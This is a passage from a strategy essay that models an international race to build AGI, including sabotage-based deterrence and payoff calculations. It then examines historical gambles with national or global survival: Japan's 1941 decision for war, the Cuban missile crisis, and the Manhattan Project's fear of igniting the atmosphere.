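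### The "suicide region"

The finance scholar David Tan argues that the United States and China will race even though both know the technology is unsafe. In *The nuclear fallacy*, an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he says they are in a "suicide region" where each fears the other side getting the technology first more than it fears the danger. He concludes that ignoring the risk is the rational choice, because a catastrophe would hit everyone but only the winner would get the prize.

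The formal argument is in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the first state to deploy it, costs that state 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. Being first is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.

Being second is worth −200, because the second state faces the same risk of catastrophe and gets none of the prize. A state that is sure its rival will deploy should therefore deploy first, even though it expects to lose 130. If a catastrophe were worth −10,000 instead, being first would be worth −1,930 and being second −2,000. Being first would still be better by 70, because the worse catastrophe lowers both values equally.

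Tan also finds that the suicide region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the example, a state wants to be first whenever the prize is above 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. But the prize that would make deployment worthwhile in itself rises from 262.5 to 2,512.5 when the harm from a catastrophe rises from 1,000 to 10,000. More of the deployments that competition encourages are therefore not worth the risk.

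The argument leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. He says this is why his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues at RAND, who found that a large enough danger can make joint restraint stable.

If the rival might also hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again, because the worse it is, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back itself. Suppose that when both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects a payoff of −165. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 21 percent chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 10,000, that threshold falls below 2 percent. Tan could reply that a rival that holds back today might deploy tomorrow,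 so the trust would have to last as long as both states could deploy.

Roussel and colleagues' thresholds also limit the suicide region. In their example with equal states, once *C* is above about 2.8, two racing states would each expect to do worse than if they had lost to a safe winner. They might still race, but only if *C* is below 8.9 and each expects the other to race. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if it is certain that its rival will race, which can't happen in Tan's model. This is because a careful state in Roussel and colleagues' model might still win and make the outcome safe, while a state that waits in Tan's model does nothing to reduce the danger.

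So governments that understand the danger could race anyway, as Tan says, but in his model they have to race only if they are sure their rivals won't stop. According to the *Lowy Institute* article, states view defeat as worse than a high probability of catastrophe, but Tan's equations don't need this assumption. In them, the state still deploys even though defeat has a value of 0 and catastrophe has a large negative value.

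The danger can even become a reason to hurry if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It then believes that being first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This adds 100 to the value of being first if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, and 1,000 if it counts as a loss of 10,000. Tan calls this added value the "saviour premium" and thinks the heads of several leading AI companies reason this way.

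Tan's main remedy is for the winner to share the prize. In the first example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of it before competition stopped pushing states into deployments that they expected to leave them worse off. But Fearon's commitment problem applies here, because nobody could force a state with overwhelming power to hand over half of what it had won. Tan also suggests making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely, which he admits is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

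He expects monitoring to help only for a while. While a rival is years from finishing, reliable monitoring lets the leader slow down and work on safety. But a state that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy its own unsafe system to avoid losing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals that don't trust each other. They argue that any state trying to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

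The threat of having its project destroyed could deter even a government that didn't care about catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal states, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50 percent to 69.5 percent. If the rival had more than a 28 percent chance of destroying the project and then winning the race, racing would no longer improve the state's chance of a safe victory. The threat could also deter a state that is behind from racing while the leader pauses.

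For the threat to work, a state has to discover a rival's project before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because other countries could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Tighter security could make sabotage harder, but the strictest measures would probably require a government to gather the work in a few places, where a single military attack could do more damage.

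Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma for the leading state. If rivals can steal its research, they can keep up, but if they can't, they may attack. A rival that knew about the project and understood its importance would have good reason not to attack only if it thought it might win the race. The race would then have to be close, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

In a war game about a race to very powerful AI, players who were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the game is weak evidence of how likely a real attack would be. But it does suggest that people who are falling behind find the argument for attacking easy to accept.

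Karl Mueller describes three ways a state could avert such attacks, according to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The state could protect its AI projects so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals reassurance or a share in the technology. The threat of retaliation is weak against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. That uncertainty makes sabotage more tempting, but it could also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

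Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of a war would be enough to enforce a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same fear, but want states to prepare openly to carry out the threat. In either case, governments need to know what would provoke an attack. A company might gradually improve its commercial AI until a foreign government decided it had gone too far, without the company's own government realising it was close to the limit.

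### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, favours a faster and more open race because it would end this kind of uncertainty sooner. She relies on Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for defence makes its rivals feel less safe, so they arm themselves too. The problem is worse when states can't tell what their rivals' weapons are for. Kreps points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and fears that the uncertain years before it arrives will be similar.

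Test results and estimates of how much computing power a project used might be enough for the openness she has in mind, which wouldn't have to include secret designs. Once AGI arrived, it could also help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, making them less likely to start a war by mistake.

Kreps's argument requires that a faster race not raise the yearly risk of war so much that it cancels the benefit of a shorter uncertain period. Suppose the risk is 2 percent a year. The chance of war is then about 33 percent over 20 years and about 18 percent over 10. But if the faster race doubles the yearly risk to 4 percent, the chance over 10 years is about 34 percent, which is no better than 20 years at the lower risk. Kreps gives reasons to think that a shorter period would be safer, but she doesn't estimate how much speed itself would add to the danger.

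Speed also affects the risk of losing control of AGI. Suppose the yearly risk of war stays at 2 percent, and the chance of losing control is 5 percent if the period lasts 20 years. Shortening the period to 10 years reduces the overall chance of disaster only if the chance of losing control stays below about 22 percent. That limit applies if war and losing control are equally bad. A government that thought human extinction was much worse than war would accept a much smaller increase.

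Openness is the other difficulty. Kreps acknowledges that it creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. She suggests that states could share information gradually, in steps that others can check. But they might then discover that they are almost level, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners.

Her proposal also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. A state that reveals fast progress helps its rivals decide when to attack, so a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its work. Openness is less risky if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of an AI race, because rivals then have less reason to attack. But if Aschenbrenner is right that the winner could overcome those weapons, a government in a fast and open race could see when its rival was about to become unbeatable,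 and might attack while it still could.

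## Have leaders knowingly gambled with national survival?

In 1941 Japan's leaders expected the United States to become unbeatable within a few years, and they attacked before it did. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Minutes, letters and secret White House tape recordings survive from these two years, so historians can compare what the leaders believed about the danger with what they did.

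### The oil embargo

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and allied with Germany and Italy since 1940. It imported about 90 percent of its oil, most of it from the United States. On 2 July 1941, at an imperial conference held formally before Emperor Hirohito, its leaders agreed to occupy the south of French Indochina, from which Japanese forces could reach the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They wrote into the decision that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States. Moriyama argues in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that most of the army and navy did not mean this and included the phrase to win over the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, who had refused to negotiate for bases unless they also planned to attack Singapore.

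Two days later Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro advised Matsuoka that Japan should abandon the Indochina plan if it could, according to a memoir by Konoe that the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack published after the war. On 24 July President Roosevelt proposed that Japan withdraw any troops it had sent, in return for an international guarantee of Indochina's neutrality. Japan occupied the territory anyway, and Roosevelt froze its assets in the United States.

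Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, explains that Roosevelt wanted to reduce Japan's oil supply without ending it, because he thought a complete embargo would provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies. But officials who favoured tougher sanctions, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, blocked Japan's payments for oil, and Roosevelt did not overrule them when he found out. Acheson later said that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack on the United States would bring anything but disaster for Japan.

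Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign. In return for restoring trade, the United States wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China. Japan's leaders feared that they would have to give up Manchuria too, which they had held since 1931, and that more demands would follow.

### What Japan's leaders knew about a long war

That summer, the Total War Research Institute, a government body that trained promising officials and officers, simulated a war with the United States. In late August it concluded that Japan would lose. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) reports that the War Ministry and army intelligence reached similar estimates. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* notes that the institute carried out studies and had no formal role in advising the government. By later accounts, War Minister General Tojo Hideki heard its findings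 and dismissed them as a desk exercise that left out the unexpected.

The men making the decision were not much more hopeful. At the imperial conference of 6 September 1941, Nagano told the Emperor that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). Even a great naval victory would not end the war, he said, and a long war was "what we least desire". He thought Japan could endure one if it seized the resources of Southeast Asia at once, but that the outcome would then depend mostly on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere. The conference committed Japan to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, University of Virginia Law Library).

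When that deadline came, Konoe wanted to accept withdrawal from China in principle and then negotiate with the Chinese to keep some troops there. He put this to his senior ministers at his home on 12 October. In *War Minister Togo's Testimony* (the title misprints his name), Tojo told the postwar tribunal in Tokyo he had replied that withdrawal would waste four years of effort and sacrifice, earn the contempt of the Chinese, and weaken Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. The navy minister, Oikawa Koshiro, said he would let the prime minister judge whether diplomacy could succeed. Konoe recalled Tojo telling him that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the veranda of Kiyomizu, a temple on a steep hillside in Kyoto. Konoe answered that someone responsible for a whole nation could not do that. He resigned within days, and Tojo replaced him.

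The Emperor had an adviser tell Tojo to reconsider the September decision from the beginning, and ministers and commanders spent a week doing so. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) records their findings. They agreed that no military action could force the United States to submit and that Germany and Italy would give little help. They thought postponing the war until March 1942 would have diplomatic advantages, but that by then the Americans would have reinforced the Philippines so heavily that Japan could no longer attack. They also expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union, but the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow began two days before Pearl Harbor.

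On 1 November the same group argued past midnight over whether to fight, to endure the embargo, or to prepare for war while still negotiating. The finance minister, Kaya Okinori, asked Nagano whether the American fleet would really attack if Japan held back, and whether the navy could beat it in three years. Nagano replied that nobody could know, and that it would be easier to fight now. Kaya and the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, opposed an early war but gave way the next day. The group set a deadline at the end of November, and an imperial conference confirmed it on 5 November. There the head of the planning board assumed that Japan would lose at most a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but it lost more than three million in 1944.

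On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, asked Japan in a note to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. Tojo testified that he and his colleagues took the note as an ultimatum and believed the Americans had already chosen war. But Japan's carriers had left for Hawaii before the note reached Tokyo, though they could still have turned back. The historian Robert Butow writes in Prologue Magazine that archival research does not support the claim that Roosevelt goaded Japan into attacking.

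On 29 November the government consulted Japan's former prime ministers. Two of them, both admirals, wanted to avoid war even if the talks failed. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled telling them that the government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate a peace, but had no definite plan for ending the war. The next day the Emperor told Tojo he had heard that the navy wanted to avoid war. Tojo suggested asking the navy's leaders directly. They expressed confidence, and the Emperor approved the war on 1 December. About three million Japanese died in the Second World War.

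### Three explanations of Japan's choice

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom Record discusses, thinks the decision was rational. Japan's leaders spent months debating two options they hated, and chose the one that served their goals better. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage, and Japanese planners correctly expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, so if war was coming anyway, 1941 was the best year for Japan to start it.

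An invented example shows how much this argument depends on the leaders' other beliefs. Suppose that keeping the empire is worth 0, giving up China and Indochina is worth −40, and total defeat is worth −100. If fighting in 1941 gives Japan a 20 percent chance of a compromise peace that preserves the empire, and otherwise ends in total defeat, war is worth −80 and Japan should give up the territory. War becomes the better choice only if a concession would probably be followed by a war on worse terms. If that later war is worth −95, its probability must exceed about 73 percent. Kaya was therefore right to ask Nagano his question, and Nagano could not answer it. The leaders treated war as inevitable mainly because they assumed the United States would keep raising its demands, and because they would not consider a smaller empire.

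They also had only a vague idea of how to get a compromise. The plan for the September conference relied on American public opinion changing after early Japanese victories or a British surrender. Many officers thought Americans were too divided and too fond of comfort to bear heavy losses. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who proposed the attack on Pearl Harbor, had lived in the United States and disagreed. He had told Konoe in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence after that.

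Prospect theory, which predicts that people gamble to avoid a sure loss, offers another explanation. *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (1997) tested it on transcripts of the leaders' discussions. Riskier policies were associated with particular reference points (the baselines against which people judge gains and losses), and the group as a whole saw its options as a choice between losses. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, concludes that war was inevitable because the army could not have accepted withdrawal from China after everything that had happened since 1931.

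The complaint that researchers infer a leader's reference point from the decision to gamble is partly met here, because they can read transcripts of what people said before deciding. But a minister who already wanted war had good reason to describe the alternative as ruin, so his words may have followed from his preference. Tojo's appeal to past sacrifices is better evidence, because a leader who compared only future results would have ignored lives already lost. Nagano's reasoning, as Konoe remembered it, also fits the theory. He compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without an operation that was very dangerous but offered some hope. Few Japanese would have died from leaving China, so the comparison works only for someone who thinks of losing the empire as a kind of death.

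Moriyama attributes the doubters' failure to the political system. The prime minister could not give orders to his cabinet, and any minister could bring it down by refusing to agree. The heads of the army and navy answered separately to the Emperor. To avoid a split, officials wrote both sides of an argument into policy documents and put off the real decision. Once these documents acquired deadlines, officials had to make a choice that nobody had fully debated.

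The army treated a war with the United States as the navy's business, and saw no need to reconsider unless the navy said plainly that it would lose. Oikawa would not say so, after the navy had spent years asking for money and steel to prepare for this war. The Japan Times (2014) quotes the historian Eri Hotta, who blames the decision on leaders' habit of "wishful thinking, self-preservation, and face-saving".

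Deadlock better explains why nobody stopped the drift towards war than why the army would not leave China. The main reason for that refusal seems to be the leaders' attachment to the empire. They may have been gambling to avoid a loss, or they may simply have valued the empire enough to take the risk, and the records don't let us separate the two cleanly. The records do show that Japan's leaders knew they could not force a victory. They were not certain of defeat, and several of their hopes were badly mistaken, but they understood that they were risking the state on events they could not control.

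### What Kennedy and Khrushchev knew

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba in the summer of 1962. He wanted to deter an American invasion after American-backed exiles tried and failed to land at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He also wanted to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later.

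Kennedy had warned in September that he would not accept such missiles. On the first evening of the crisis, he was recorded saying that he should have said the United States didn't care. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles made little difference to the military balance. Kennedy worried mainly that if he backed down after a public warning, Khrushchev would doubt his promise to defend West Berlin. He also feared that if he attacked Cuba, Khrushchev would seize West Berlin, leaving the United States to choose between losing the city and using nuclear weapons.

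Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites. Kennedy came to prefer a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October, because it gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships round before anyone fired, and he could still order an air strike later. An air force general had also told him that even a large strike might miss some of the missiles, and any that survived could be fired at American cities. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

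In his defiant first letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 23, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) called the blockade a serious threat to peace and accused the Americans of aggression against Cuba and the Soviet Union. In private he was frightened. According to notes of a meeting on 22 October, he had told his colleagues that he had meant to deter a war, and that an American attack and a Soviet reply could now lead to a very large one. He ordered most of the ships still carrying weapons to turn back. By 25 October he had told the same colleagues he would remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and he made that offer in a private letter the next day.

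### The secret part of the settlement

On 27 October Khrushchev added a public demand that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey, close to the Soviet border. That day a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow. Khrushchev thought Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was responsible, according to a discussion published by the Center for a Free Cuba (2020). Castro had ordered his own gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft that morning, and he defended this in *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* (1962) as a response to a new danger.

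Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a plane, but Kennedy now decided to wait. Most of the advisers also opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles, because they thought it would look like selling out Turkey, an ally. Kennedy thought little of the missiles, which were obsolete. He said that if the United States invaded Cuba after refusing a trade, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war".

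That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert offered a public promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He also said the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced on the radio the next morning that he would remove the missiles. The Jupiters were gone by the following April.

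Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a further concession. If Khrushchev had refused, an intermediary was ready to ask the head of the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, which Kennedy could then accept. We can't be sure Kennedy would have used this plan, but it suggests he was willing to accept a good deal of embarrassment to avoid an invasion.

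Because the deal was secret, most Americans believed for years that Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. A later president who studied the published story could have concluded that an opponent will retreat if one refuses to bargain, when both leaders had bargained.

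### The dangers neither leader could see

While Kennedy was considering an invasion, American intelligence thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000. They also had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for short-range use against ships and troops. American photographs had shown launchers that could carry such warheads, but Kennedy did not know the warheads were there. McNamara learned this only in 1992, at a conference in Havana.

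Khrushchev knew about the warheads and had forbidden his commander in Cuba to use them without permission from Moscow, but the warheads had no locks to stop officers from firing them. In *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs describes Soviet troops moving nuclear cruise missiles to within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo on the night of 26 October. If the Americans had landed, a Soviet officer who had lost contact with Moscow could have started a nuclear war that neither government had ordered.

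A similar danger arose at sea on 27 October. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and it was very hot inside. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer travelling on B-59, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing, and accounts differ on whether the most dangerous moment came before or after the submarine surfaced. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about it at the time.

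When people say that Kennedy accepted a certain risk of war, they may mean the risk he perceived or the actual risk. The best-known figure comes from Sorensen's 1965 biography, *Kennedy*. Sorensen reports that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". This is Sorensen's recollection of a remark about how likely war had seemed, and nobody has found such an estimate on the tapes.

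Other people in the room thought the danger was much smaller. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the risk of nuclear war was small, perhaps as high as 1 in 100, because both leaders were careful and in control. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had been confident about the outcome because the United States was so much stronger. Kennedy's estimate might include a war without nuclear weapons, which Bundy's excludes, but even so the estimates differ too much to show how large a risk the American government thought it was taking. Bundy and Taylor also formed their opinions without knowing about B-59, and Taylor had recommended attacking Cuba without knowing that its defenders had nuclear weapons.

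Kennedy's figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier brinkmanship calculation, in which a government that considered nuclear war a hundred times as bad as giving way should stand firm only if the risk of war was below 1 or 2 percent, depending on how likely its opponent was to yield. He may have exaggerated afterwards. He may also have seen the danger grow far beyond what he would have accepted at the start of the crisis, which would explain why he was so ready to trade by 27 October.

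### Castro's letter

On the night of 26 October Castro went to the Soviet embassy in Havana and dictated a letter to Khrushchev. He expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air strike, and called an invasion the "second variant".

His request applied only to the second. In the translation published by the JFK Library, he wrote that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons. An invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution. The translation in the Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022) is softer, with an invasion being the right moment to consider eliminating the danger. Castro wanted the Soviet Union to be the first to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded with conventional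 ones, and Khrushchev understood him that way. Neither translation has him asking for an attack on the United States while Cuba was still at peace.

Khrushchev replied on 30 October, after the settlement. He wrote that Castro had proposed a nuclear first strike, which would have started a world war. The United States and the Soviet Union would both have suffered enormous losses, he wrote, and Cuba would have burned first. He called the proposal wrong but said he understood Castro's reasons. Castro answered the next day in a letter that dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* also discusses. He denied asking the Soviet Union to attack without provocation, since an invasion would already have made the Americans the aggressors. He added that he and his colleagues had known a nuclear war would annihilate Cuba but still had not asked the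 Soviet Union to withdraw the missiles.

Castro was clearly saying that he was prepared to see his country destroyed. He was 36 and securely in power, so he still had much to lose. He seems to have thought that an American occupation would end Cuba's independence and its revolution, and that this was worse than death. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he had since learned, it hadn't been worth it.

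He also didn't control the weapons, and nobody knows whether he would have written the same letter if the decision had been his alone. But if he meant it, the world was safer because the missiles belonged to a government that had less at stake in Cuba than the Cubans did.

### How far the two cases support the assumption

Castro and the Japanese leaders accepted a very high risk of national ruin because they thought the alternative was subjection. Both cases fit the earlier distinction between a state's survival and its people's, since neither enemy planned to kill the population. Japan's leaders were defending an empire and a rank among the great powers, and Castro was defending a revolution.

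Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev faced anything like subjection in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy risked nuclear war mainly to keep his promises credible, and Khrushchev to protect an ally and improve his position in the arms race. The crisis is less reassuring than it first appears, because both governments created a serious risk of catastrophe for fairly ordinary reasons. Both men backed down when the danger had become concrete. By then a pilot had been killed, ships had approached the blockade line, and an invasion force was assembling in Florida.

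Before attacking Pearl Harbor, Japan's leaders had no warning like the one Kennedy got from the U-2. They were already running out of oil, while defeat was only a forecast for 1943 or 1944. They also couldn't withdraw from China in secret, whereas the Americans could remove their missiles from Turkey and tell almost nobody. Kennedy could lift a blockade the next day, but Japan couldn't take back its attack. A government deciding whether to build superintelligence might be closer to Japan's position than to Kennedy's. It would see its rival's progress, but the catastrophe would be a prediction, and it might get no warning like the U-2's before taking a step it couldn't reverse.

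Two cases can't establish how leaders usually behave, and the cases historians can study are not a fair sample. Historians can study Japan's failed gamble because people and archives survived it. If a gamble with everyone's survival had failed, nobody would be left to study it. Suppose ten worlds each went through October 1962, and the crisis ended in a war that killed everyone in three of them. Historians in the surviving worlds would all find that the two leaders had drawn back in time, and they would find the same thing if the war had destroyed nine worlds instead of three.

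In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads people to underestimate the risk of any event that would have prevented them from existing. The effect applies completely to human extinction but only partly to the missile crisis, because a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors, especially in the southern hemisphere, and some of them would have written its history. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying near misses such as B-59, which leave evidence even when no catastrophe follows.

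Even without this effect, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 would be weaker evidence that leaders have kept the risk low than people often assume. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that careful leaders have kept the risk at 0.1 percent a year and that it has been 1 percent. The chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is 92 percent in the first case and 45 percent in the second. After seeing those eighty years, this person should raise the probability of the first case from 50 percent to about 67 percent. That leaves a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent, in which case a nuclear war in the next eighty years is more likely than not.

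Kennedy's own advisers disagreed about whether prudence or luck had prevented nuclear war. Bundy credited the prudence of the two leaders. McNamara, after learning in Havana about the warheads in Cuba, came to believe that prudence had not been enough. "We lucked out", he said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*.

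## Have governments accepted risks to all of humanity?

In 1942, some of the physicists who later built the first atomic bomb asked whether a single explosion might kill everyone on Earth.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a small meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb heated the nearby air enough to start this reaction, the energy might heat the air further out, and the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the bomb work at the University of Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men discussed the danger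 at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, worked through the problem himself and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that he quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when Oppenheimer came back.

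The fullest early version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. In very hot air, fast electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The three men calculated the rates of energy gain and loss over a wide range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch.

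Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. A real fireball heats the air to a few million degrees. To bring enough air to the dangerous temperature, a fission bomb would have to use up well over a thousand tonnes of material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The electrons in such a large fireball would also lose energy to the light around them, which would stop the reaction.

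The three men sounded surer in some places than in others. They began the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, by writing that no self-propagating chain reaction "is likely to be started", and ended it by calling a chain reaction in air impossible. On the last page, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

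Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to find out. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the laboratory didn't directly tell the young experimenters the purpose of the measurement. The experimenters found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, ruled out the danger for the oceans as well as the air. The sea would need twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

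### Compton's threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells it, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. The figure supposedly came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Compton's limit.

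If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was very strict by the standards of the AI debate. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government builds superintelligence at a 10 percent risk. Compton's limit, put into the break-even formula for a race against a rival that pauses, means treating the end of the world as about 333,000 times as bad as success is good. But about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who counted only the living, and expected the bomb to shorten the war by a day, could have accepted a higher risk than Compton did.

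Bethe rejected Buck's story. He wrote in 1976 that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that a nuclear explosion had no chance of igniting the atmosphere. He also believed that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe was right about the physics, but he could only guess what Compton had been thinking. The 1946 report contains no probabilities, which is a better reason to doubt the story. It compares energy gains with energy losses, and that kind of calculation can't produce a figure like three in a million.

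Any remaining risk came mostly from the possibility that the physicists had made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, examines this problem. If an argument would rule out disaster when sound, the remaining risk is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that the physicists had missed something important, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if they had. The total risk would then be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit, even though the physicists' calculation showed no danger.

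The physicists made mistakes that summer. Bethe recalled that they had thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found that this was very difficult. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions about the test had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

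Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, a summary of a talk, describes Fermi as seriously worried and says he gave a 10 percent chance of "a miracle". But it dates the first atomic test to 1954 instead of 1945, so Bethe's memory is more reliable. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the explosion, was stunned by how long the flash lasted and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

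### Did any political leader know?

According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer went ahead in 1942 because they feared that German scientists would build a bomb for Hitler. That reason disappeared before the test. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because of the investigators' finding, but hardly any of his colleagues did.

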